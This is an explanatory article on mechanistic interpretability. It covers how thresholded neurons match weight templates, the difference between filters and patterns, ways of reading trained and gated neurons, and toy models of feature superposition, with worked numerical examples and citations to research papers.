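# Reading Features from Single Neurons and from Superposed Representations

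## How a thresholded neuron matches a pattern

An artificial neuron is the basic unit of a neural network, the kind of program behind current image classifiers and language models. It receives a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side on the same input, and their activations feed later parts of the network. Training sets the weights and biases by starting them at random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples.

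A finished network therefore works without anyone having decided what any neuron is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what the neurons do by examining trained networks. Even GPT-2 XL, a small and old language model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. But each neuron is simple. It compares its input with a pattern held in its weights and responds when the match is good enough.

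### The formula

In symbols, a neuron computes

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is the input, w the list of weights, b the bias, f the fixed function and y the activation. The term w·x is the dot product, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and it serves here as a match score.

The simplest image classifiers use the score directly, without applying f. Stanford's *CS231n 10th Anniversary Lecture 2* (2025) describes one for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Ten rows of weights turn those numbers into ten scores, one for each class of object. An older version of the course notes, *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), describes each row as a template that the classifier compares with the image. In the notes' example, ships tend to have water around them, so one would expect the "ship" row to have positive weights for blue, which raise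 the score, and negative weights for red and green, which lower it.

The word "template" suggests that the score measures resemblance, and it partly does. The dot product also has a geometric form:

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists regarded as arrows in space (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), and θ is the angle between the arrows. The cosine is the quality of the match. It is 1 when the input points exactly along the template, 0 when the two are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The length |x| is the strength of the input, and it has nothing to do with resemblance. A neuron with a negative bias responds when w·x is greater than −b, which is the same as

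cos θ > −b / (|w| |x|)

so the match that it requires gets looser as the input gets stronger. A high score can mean a good match or a loud input, and the score alone does not tell an observer which.

The function f turns the score into a response. A hard step outputs 1 when w·x + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, w·x + b), which is also zero below the threshold but grows with the score above it. ReLU is better suited to training, which adjusts weights by following slopes. A step is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a small change to a weight almost never changes the output or shows which way to adjust the weight. ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever the neuron is active.

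### A detector for a vertical bar

Take a black-and-white image of 3 by 3 pixels, with 1 for a lit pixel and 0 for a dark one. Let a neuron have weights of +1 on the middle column and −1 everywhere else, with a bias of −2.5:

```
−1  +1  −1
−1  +1  −1
−1  +1  −1
```

The template is a vertical bar in the middle of a dark field. The length of w is 3, since its nine squared entries add up to 9.

| Image | Score w·x | Length of x | Cosine | Score plus bias | ReLU output |
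| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical bar, middle column | 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same bar, one pixel missing | 2 | 1.41 | 0.47 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The same bar, one stray pixel added | 2 | 2.00 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar, middle row | −1 | 1.73 | −0.19 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Vertical bar, left column | −3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −5.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires for only one of the 512 possible images, the full vertical bar in the middle, because no other arrangement of lit pixels scores 3. The bar in the left column scores lower than the horizontal bar, although a person would say it has the same shape as the middle one. The template matches a vertical bar in only one position, so detecting vertical bars anywhere in the image would take several such neurons.

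The bias sets how much error the neuron tolerates. Raising it from −2.5 to −1.5 lowers the threshold to a score of 1.5, so the neuron accepts ten images: the perfect bar, the three bars with a pixel missing, and the six with a stray pixel. At −0.5 it accepts 46. The weights are the same in all three cases, so someone who looked only at them would see a vertical bar but could not tell how strict the detector is.

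The second and third rows of the table show how the score mixes match and strength. A missing pixel and a stray pixel both give a score of 2, but the cosines differ. The bar with a stray pixel is a worse match, but its extra light makes up the difference. The effect is clearer with shades of grey. A perfect bar at 80% brightness scores 2.4, which is too low to activate the neuron. A bar with one pixel missing and the other two at 150% brightness scores 3.0, the same as the perfect bar at normal brightness, so later parts of the network that receive only this activation can't distinguish the two. Doubling the brightness of the perfect bar raises its score to 6 and its ReLU output from 0.5 to 3.5, while a hard step would output 1 in both cases.

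### Where neurons sit in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout in terms that much later work has adopted. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

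Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. It carries the sum of the original token's numbers and everything that earlier layers have added, and each layer "reads" from it and "writes" to it by multiplying with a matrix of weights. With r for the contents of the stream at one token, an MLP layer of the plain kind computes

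h = f(W_in r + b_in), then adds W_out h to r

Each neuron in a language model has a row of W_in, which is the template it matches, and a column of W_out, which holds what it adds to the stream when it is active. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that earlier work interpreted neurons in this way, as detectors of patterns in text that promote particular words as the next output.

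Işık's *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* gives a toy example in which the input is the name Michael Jordan. Three rows of W_in test whether "Michael" is present, whether "Jordan" is present, and whether both are present together. ReLU turns each score into a yes or a no, the matching columns of W_out add up to "plays basketball", and the layer adds that to the residual stream. The third test shows why the threshold is useful. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to a neuron's score, a bias of −1.5 keeps the neuron silent for either name alone and lets it fire for both. Without a threshold, either name alone would produce half the response that both produce together.

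Real models depart from this scheme in two ways that matter for reading their neurons. First, they normalise the length of the stream before an MLP layer receives it. Llama 3, a family of openly available models from Meta, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The resulting list has nearly the same length for every input, apart from a learned rescaling of the separate entries. This removes most of the trouble with loud inputs, and the score follows the angle much more closely than it does in the pixel example. Some of the trouble remains, because a feature that makes up a small part of a crowded stream still gets a small share of the fixed length.

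The second departure is the function f. Llama 3 uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a score z by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. Its MLP layers are also gated, which means that each neuron has two rows of input weights. SiLU acts on the score from one row, and the model multiplies the result by the score from the other. Such a neuron has two templates, and its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. It has no sharp point at which it switches on, so researchers who call it active have usually picked the threshold themselves.

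MLP layers typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Shilov and colleagues study, six layers have 86,016 neurons in total, or 14,336 each.

### Features, directions and the neuron basis

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any. A readout is a rule that infers from weights or activations whether a feature is present. The crudest readout checks whether a single neuron's activation is above a threshold.

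Other readouts use several neurons at once, and they are easier to understand if a layer's activations are pictured as a point in space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a network of only three neurons. A researcher averages the activations for many inputs about cats and gets, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). Each neuron is one axis of a three-dimensional activation space, and the direction from the origin to that point is a weighted combination of neurons, with a large weight on the first, none on the second and a smaller weight on the third. To test whether a new input is about cats, the researcher takes the dot product of its activations with this direction and checks whether the score is high. Interpretability researchers call this readout a linear probe, and it uses the same formula as a single neuron, with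 activations in place of pixels.

Işık distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. A feature is linearly represented if changing the activations along some direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and it is linearly accessible if a probe can extract it. A successful probe is evidence that a later layer could use the feature, since later layers also begin with dot products, but it does not prove that the network uses that direction.

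Each axis of a layer's activation space corresponds to a single neuron, and together these axes form the neuron basis. They are special because the function f acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have scores of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The residual stream is different because, normalisation aside, only matrices act on it. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to compensate, and the model would behave identically even though each axis of the stream would mean something new.

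Researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis and that the residual stream does not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis, and Arora and colleagues accordingly take the neuron basis to be the activations inside the MLP layer, before W_out mixes them. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to look for features along its axes, but it doesn't guarantee that they are there.

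A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to one. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

The bar detector is easy to read because its weights lie on pixels, so anyone can see the bar in them, and because the feature has a neuron to itself. Neither condition necessarily holds deep inside a trained network. A neuron's weights there apply to a stream whose axes have no fixed meaning, so they may not show which feature it detects, and a feature may not have its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to correspond to clean features. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had once shared that view, argued in an October 2026 essay that most neurons do have one main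 function. thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

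## When a neuron's weights show what it detects

The bar detector's weights look like a bar because a person chose them. Training adjusts weights only to reduce errors, and whether the trained weights look like anything recognizable depends on which errors the network made during training.

### Weights as a sum of mistakes

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is a neuron with a hard threshold and a very simple training rule. Each training example is an input x with a label t, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The neuron answers "yes" if w·x + b is above zero. A right answer changes nothing. After a wrong answer, the rule is

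w ← w + t x and b ← b + t

The neuron adds to its weights any example that it wrongly rejected and subtracts any example that it wrongly accepted. If the weights start at zero, nothing else ever goes into them, so they end as

w = m₁t₁x₁ + m₂t₂x₂ + … + mₙtₙxₙ

where mᵢ is the number of times the neuron got example i wrong. An example that it always got right leaves no trace.

Suppose the training data are four images of 3 by 3 pixels: the vertical bar in the middle (V), the horizontal bar in the middle (H), and the vertical bars on the left (L) and right (R). The right answer is "yes" for V and "no" for the others. The neuron starts from zero and sees the images in that order. It rejects V, because a score of 0 is not above the threshold, and so adds V to its weights and 1 to its bias. It then accepts H, which shares the centre pixel with V and now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and so it subtracts H.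 After that it gets all four images right, and training stops at w = V − H with a bias of 0:

```
 0  +1   0
−1   0  −1
 0  +1   0
```

The centre pixel belongs to the vertical bar, but its weight is 0 because H contains it too and the two contributions cancel. L and R don't appear in the weights. If L had come second instead of H, training would have stopped at V − L, which also gets all four images right. Those weights are +1 down the middle column and −1 down the left one. The weights therefore depend on the order of the examples as well as on the task.

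A sum like this looks like a picture only if the examples in it resemble one another. In the Stanford course notes, the template for "horse" has two heads because some horses in the training photographs face left and others face right. The 3 by 3 images are a more extreme case, since the three possible vertical bars add up to a fully lit square, and so do the three horizontal bars. The two sets therefore have the same total score for any choice of weights, so no single neuron can accept every vertical bar and reject every horizontal bar.

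Current networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps down the slope of the error. In its plain form, each step adds a multiple of the input to a neuron's weights. The multiple depends on how much a change in that neuron's score would have reduced the error. The trained weights are therefore their random starting values plus a weighted sum of inputs. Popular variants such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the sum is no longer exact, but the weights are still a blend of the neuron's inputs.

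### Filters and patterns

The missing centre pixel is an example of a problem that Haufe and colleagues analysed in 2014 for neuroscientists who decode brain recordings with linear classifiers. They distinguished between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the input, and a pattern, how the signal appears in the input. A filter can look quite different from the corresponding pattern.

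If a neuron's two inputs are x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, with the same noise in both, the best weights for recovering the signal are (1, −1), since x₁ − x₂ equals the signal. The signal appears only in x₁, and the neuron has a weight on x₂ because subtracting x₂ removes the noise. Reading the weights as a template would wrongly suggest that the neuron detects something positive in the first input and negative in the second.

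The correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, C, whose entries measure how much each pair of inputs varies together:

pattern = C w

With a signal of variance 1 and independent noise of variance 4, the variance of x₁ is 5, the variance of x₂ is 4, and their covariance is 4. The first entry of the pattern is then 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 and the second is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. The pattern is (1, 0), as it should be. This works because C w is the covariance of each input with the neuron's score. (For several neurons with correlated scores, the full formula has another factor to undo that correlation.)

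The same correction repairs the perceptron's picture. If the four images are equally common, the pattern for w = V − H, scaled up to whole numbers, is

```
−1  +5  −1
−4  +2  −4
−1  +5  −1
```

The middle column is now positive from top to bottom, including the centre pixel, and everything else is negative.

The two readings are useful for different purposes. The filter shows how the score changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In the first example, raising x₂ lowers the score. The pattern shows what tends to be present when the score is high, including things that merely accompany the signal, such as the water around a ship, even if the neuron gives them no weight. Computing the pattern also requires C, which comes from data and can't be derived from the weights.

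### Reading small trained networks

Some real networks have weights that look like pictures. Igarashi, Yee and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of cavitation position on the velocity of a laser-induced microjet*, trained a classifier on photographs of a tube of ink just after a laser pulse. The pulse drives out a jet of liquid, and small bubbles form in the tube. The classifier had five hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the input and the output, and had to separate the fastest 250 of 1,000 jets from the slowest 250. It averaged 99.2% accuracy on images held back from training. The researchers then arranged each hidden neuron's weights in the shape of the photograph. Three neurons had weights close to zero everywhere. The other two had blobs where bubbles form, with opposite signs. The result is probably this clear because every photograph shows the same tube in the same position,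 so the bubbles line up from one example to the next.

The signs of the weights still took some work to interpret, because bubbles are dark in these photographs, with pixel values near 0. A bubble over a positive weight therefore lowers the neuron's score. In the clearer of the two neurons, a high score counts towards "slow", so the positive weights mark where fast jets have bubbles.

The map is also nearly blank at one position where 152 of the 250 slow images have bubbles. Igarashi and colleagues conclude that bubbles there hardly affect the speed of the jet. A blank in a filter is weak evidence for that, because a pixel can vary with the answer and still get no weight if other pixels already supply the information. Their counts are evidence against this conclusion, since bubbles at this position fall from 163 in the slowest quarter of the jets to 56 in the fastest.

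Luther and Seung (2022), in *Kernel Similarity Matching with Hebbian Neural Networks*, varied how strict the match was. They trained 800 neurons, without labels, on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Each neuron's match score was

|w| |x| (cos θ)^α

which is the ordinary dot product when α = 1. Larger values of α favour close matches. An image at a cosine of 0.8 scores twice as high as an equally bright one at 0.4 when α = 1, and sixteen times as high when α = 4. At α = 1 the learned weights were complicated mixtures of digits. Recognisable digits began to appear at α = 2, and at α = 4 nearly all the neurons had weights that looked like a whole digit. The researchers attribute this to the sharper tuning. A neuron that responds to fewer images gets its weights from images that are more alike, which is the condition that the perceptron's sum has to meet.

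Readable weights did not improve classification here. When Luther and Seung trained a classifier on the neurons' outputs, it did about equally well for α = 2, 3 and 4.

The raw weights in this network are also an incomplete guide to what a neuron responds to, because the neurons inhibit one another. A neuron's response depends on its neighbours' weights as well as its own. So the researchers also computed a "linearized response" for each neuron, the set of weights s for which s·x best approximates its actual response y:

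s = (0.1 I + ⟨xxᵀ⟩)⁻¹ ⟨yx⟩

The angle brackets are averages over the images. I is the identity matrix, and a small multiple of it keeps the inversion stable. At α = 1 these were fine-grained textures that resembled no digit, even though the network did its assigned task almost perfectly. At α = 2 many of them looked like strokes or edges in a small part of the image, which the raw weights had not shown. They grew towards whole digits as α increased further.

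The linearized response is also a filter. The inverse matrix in its formula removes the correlations between pixels, whereas Haufe's correction restores them. The last factor by itself, ⟨yx⟩, is an average of the images weighted by the neuron's response and is closer to a pattern.

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. They took each neuron's threshold from its bias and recorded which neurons each image pushed above threshold. To see what a hidden neuron had learned, they averaged the images that activated it and subtracted the average of those that did not. This difference is proportional to the covariance between each pixel and the neuron's on-off state, so it is a pattern in Haufe's sense.

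Yerrapati and colleagues read only the last set of weights directly, as a table of sixteen hidden neurons by ten digits. Neurons 6 and 8 count towards a 0, and neurons 4 and 5 count against it. Neuron 3 counts strongly towards a 3, and neuron 8 counts against that digit. No digit depends on just one hidden neuron. The table makes sense only to someone who already knows what neurons 3 and 8 respond to, which came from the images.

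### What changes with depth

The same difficulty affects every layer after the first, because each layer of a deep network takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). First-layer weights, like those of the bar detector, apply to pixels. A second-layer neuron might have a weight of +1 on neuron 12 and −1 on neuron 40, and we can't interpret those weights until we know what neurons 12 and 40 detect. A mistake about either one carries over into the account of the second-layer neuron, and from there to the layers above it.

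The function f adds to the problem because it makes each input's effect depend on all the other inputs. An input that raises a neuron's score has no effect if the score stays below the threshold. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* gives this as one reason why researchers generally can't explain how a layer's weights construct the features they extract from its activations. In a transformer, a reader also has to first find the directions in the residual stream that carry features, and these overlap if the features are in superposition.

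Most research on deep neurons therefore relies on other methods. The simplest is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Researchers call these inputs top-activating examples or dataset examples.

A second method, feature visualization, creates an input. It starts from an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. It then adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. The method needs some constraint on the image, since otherwise the pixel values would keep growing.

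Feature visualization and top-activating examples fall on different sides of Haufe's distinction between filters and patterns. For a neuron in the first layer, the slope of the score with respect to the pixels is the weight vector w, so the image of a given length with the highest score is a scaled copy of w. Feature visualization extends this way of viewing filters to deeper layers. Top-activating examples are real inputs, so, like patterns, they include whatever usually accompanies the feature.

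OpenAI's 2021 paper *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* applied both methods to CLIP, a vision system. One CLIP neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. No single picture could serve as a template for all three, but OpenAI found most neurons in this version of CLIP easy to interpret because the different things a neuron responded to usually shared a theme.

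Feature visualization is hard to apply to text because words are discrete and can't be changed in small steps. Researchers studying language models rely more on dataset examples, which cover only the strongest responses unless the researchers deliberately sample weaker ones.

In language models, the vocabulary can help researchers interpret a neuron's weights. A transformer's last step scores each token by comparing the residual stream with that token's direction, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. A neuron's column of W_out is a vector in the same stream, so a researcher can compare it with the token directions to rank the tokens that the neuron promotes. The researcher can compare the neuron's input weights with those directions too.

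The best-known use of this idea is in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021), which describes an MLP layer as a memory. Each neuron's row of W_in is a key, and its column of W_out is the value stored under that key. A text that matches the key retrieves the value in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues used dataset examples to identify the pattern each key matches, and found shallow patterns in the lower layers and more semantic ones in the upper layers. The values tended to favour tokens that could plausibly follow the key's pattern, but mainly in the upper layers. This is unsurprising, since a vector from a lower layer passes through many more layers before it reaches the output, and comparing the value directly with the vocabulary leaves out their effect.

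### Two templates and two signs

The key-value picture assumes one key per neuron, but the gated neurons of most current language models have two. In symbols, the activation of such a neuron is

SiLU(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For negative z this is slightly below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28, so the first match acts as a soft gate on the second. The second match passes through no function at all, and its sign decides the sign of the activation whenever the gate is open. A positive activation adds the neuron's output column to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it.

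The two scores have four possible combinations of signs. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that collects examples for each combination separately. They ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded every neuron's activations. One neuron in the final layer shows how misleading weights can be. Its output column closely matches the direction for "again", and both of its input templates match the opposite of that direction. Because the two templates are so similar, the researchers expected the two scores to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation mostly positive.

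| Gate score | Second score | Activation if the scores are ±3 and ±2 | What they found for this neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | 5.72 | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | −5.72 | 67.7% of cases; the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| − | + | −0.28 | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | 0.28 | 17.34% of cases; in the strongest, "again" is often the right next word or a plausible one |

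The prediction from the weights was wrong for at least two thirds of the activations. Two similar templates give similar results on most possible inputs, but the inputs a model actually receives fill only part of that space. The covariance correction is needed for the same reason.

The clearest behaviour also appeared in an unlikely place, when both scores are negative. SiLU then outputs a small negative number, and multiplying it by the other negative score gives a small positive activation. This strengthens "again" where the model already ranks it highly, for example after "once". Gerstner and Schütze point out that a tool that records only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed these cases. They did not find the much more common second combination obviously related to "again". Arithmetically, though, it subtracts the "again" direction, which would make sense where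 the text calls for a different adverb.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) also finds that negative scores matter in a small group of neurons. These neurons separate similar inputs, and their output distributions are far from a bell curve. Many researchers still treat a neuron as inactive when its score is negative, a habit left over from ReLU. The paper studies a selected group, so it does not show that negative scores are equally important in all neurons.

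Comparing a gated neuron's weights with each other can still reveal a good deal about it. If the neuron's output column points the same way as w_in, then while the gate is open, the neuron strengthens whatever the stream already contains along that direction, whether positive or negative. If the two point in opposite directions, the neuron weakens that component instead. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), an earlier paper by Gerstner and Schütze, measured the cosine between w_in and the output column in 12 models. In every model, the median was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. This comparison identifies the kind of operation a neuron performs, but not the feature.

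Pearce and colleagues instead study gated layers without the SiLU. Each neuron then computes the product (w_gate·x)(w_in·x), which expands into a sum over pairs of inputs with a fixed coefficient for each pair. With no threshold, the weights determine every interaction in the layer. The drawback is that the models in general use have the SiLU.

The two signs also matter for counting readable neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata audits Qwen3-32B, an open language model with gated layers. He counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons, and estimates that roughly 90% of them have one main job. A pole appears to be one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's activation can go. This definition fits his reading of a neuron in an image model. V-shaped contours activate that neuron, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher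 Who Helped Prove AI* reports that rounded shapes push it the other way.

On this reading, a claim about 90% of poles is weaker than one about 90% of neurons. A neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs, and a description of it has to give both. If clean poles were distributed independently, only about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. A pole can also mix two of the four sign combinations, because the activation is positive whether the two scores are both positive or both negative. In the OLMo neuron, the positive pole would include both the readable "again" cases and a combination in which Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern.

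## The case that features are spread across neurons

In two of its four sign combinations, the "again" neuron in OLMo fired on text where Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern. There may be no feature in those cases, or the features may lie along directions that involve many neurons. If so, each neuron would represent part of several features, and no single neuron would have a simple description.

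This idea is much older than current networks. In the 1980s the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasted local representations, which give each concept its own unit, with distributed ones, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how to add several such patterns together in one set of units and recover each with a dot product. Recovery is exact if the patterns are at right angles and approximate if they overlap. Neuroscientists had a similar debate about the brain. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recall that the "grandmother cell", a neuron for one particular person, began as a joke. The human neuron that became famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

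In the modern argument, a language model has a use for an enormous number of features, including ones for individual people whose names come up less than once in a million tokens, but it has a fixed number of neurons. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive almost all the time. If rare features share neurons instead, the network can represent many more of them, with occasional confusion between them. Elhage and colleagues describe such a network as "noisily simulating" a much larger one that has a neuron for every feature.

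### A network with known features

The hypothesis is hard to test in a real network because nobody knows in advance what the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on data whose features they had chosen.

An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a list h of only d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

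h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, so the readout of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the interference. Training minimises the squared error of the readouts, weighted by how important each feature is:

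L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over features and inputs.

Without the ReLU, this error behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first part falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, storing more than d features always raises the second part more than it lowers the first, so the network keeps the d most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

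When features are rare, the ReLU reduces the errors caused by interference between them. If only one feature is active, any other feature whose direction has a negative dot product with the active feature's direction gets a readout below zero, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. A small positive dot product also does little harm, because a slightly negative bias cancels it. Errors remain when several features are active together, but this happens less often when features are sparser.

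The training results fit this account. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Why the change is abrupt

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the smallest possible case, two features that must share a single number, to show what happens when a network stops dropping a feature and starts overlapping it with another. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can store h = x₁ and drop the second feature, or store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The shared code fails only when both features are present,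 because they cancel to give h = 0 and the network misses both.

If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, the average error is Ip for dropping feature 2, p for dropping feature 1, and (1 + I)p² for sharing.

| Importance of feature 2 | Probability p | Drop feature 2 | Drop feature 1 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.50 | **0.50** | 1.00 |
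| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.015** |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.04** |

When the features are common, the more important one gets the dimension to itself, but when they are rare, sharing is better in both cases. The errors change smoothly with p and I, but the best weights jump from one arrangement to another where two of the errors are equal. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. They trained ten networks at each of many settings, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs containing a given feature from 1% to 100%. The results fell into three regions with sharp borders, in which feature 2 was dropped, was in superposition, or had the dimension to itself.

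According to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout of h = x₁ − x₂ can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), about 99% when p is 0.01. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

### Five features in two dimensions

If the pentagon's five feature directions have length 1 and are spaced at equal angles, one of the two units holds the cosine of each direction's angle and the other holds the sine.

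| Feature | Angle | Unit 1 (cosine) | Unit 2 (sine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

When the network is shown one feature at a time and a unit counts as active above 0.5, unit 1 responds only to feature 1, so it looks like a clean detector. Unit 2 responds to features 2 and 3, so it looks polysemantic. Both impressions depend on how the pentagon is oriented relative to the axes. Rotating the whole pentagon by 18 degrees makes unit 2 respond only to feature 2 and unit 1 respond to features 1 and 5. The network's output stays the same because this toy model applies no function to h itself and so has no privileged basis.

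Reading along the features' own directions works better. When a single feature is active at full strength, the readouts are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours in the pentagon, and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore correctly classifies all five features as active or inactive.

Errors begin when two features are active at once. Features 2 and 5 add up to h = (0.62, 0), because their sines cancel. This point lies in the direction of feature 1, whose readout is 0.62, so feature 1 is wrongly detected. The readouts of features 2 and 5 are only 0.19, so the network misses both. A better readout can't fix this if features vary in strength, since feature 1 alone at a strength of 0.62 produces the same h. The network does detect neighbouring pairs correctly. For example, features 1 and 2 together give readouts of 1.31 each, and all the others are at −0.5 or below. The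 threshold therefore handles five of the ten possible pairs correctly, but fails on every larger combination.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. The table below compares the pentagon with a network that gives features 1 and 2 a unit each and always outputs "absent" for the rest. The five features occur independently and always at full strength.

| Probability of each feature | Pentagon, all five answers right | One unit per feature, all five answers right |
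| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 68% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 97% |

Some overlap is unavoidable here. Shi and colleagues show that for n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions must add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For five features in two dimensions, this bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. About 87% of the pentagon's total comes from negative overlaps, which cause no error when only one feature is active.

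Elhage and colleagues found other regular shapes in larger toy networks, including triangles and tetrahedrons. They suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

### Thousands of dimensions

A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with d. Two random directions have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. With d = 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

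Now suppose that 100 other features are active, each with a strength of 1. Their contributions to the readout of one feature have random signs and mostly cancel, so they grow with the square root of their number:

noise ≈ √(k/d) = √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16

Here k is the number of active features. The readout is about 1 if the feature is present and about 0 if it is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations from either value. The chance of a false alarm is then about 0.07% for each absent feature, which is low enough when reading a single feature. But the network may store 100,000 features, which would give around 69 false alarms per input, alongside the 100 features that are present.

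Reducing that to a single false alarm would require limiting the number of features active at once to about 56. Each feature would then be present on an average of 0.06% of inputs. Storing a million features lowers the limit only to about 45, so false alarms depend much more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result of the same form. They simplify the toy model by making every feature either 0 or 1 and requiring only that ReLU(WᵀWx + b) be positive for exactly the features that are present. If the directions are spread evenly enough and the active features are chosen at random, the model meets this requirement with high probability as long as k is well below d/log n.

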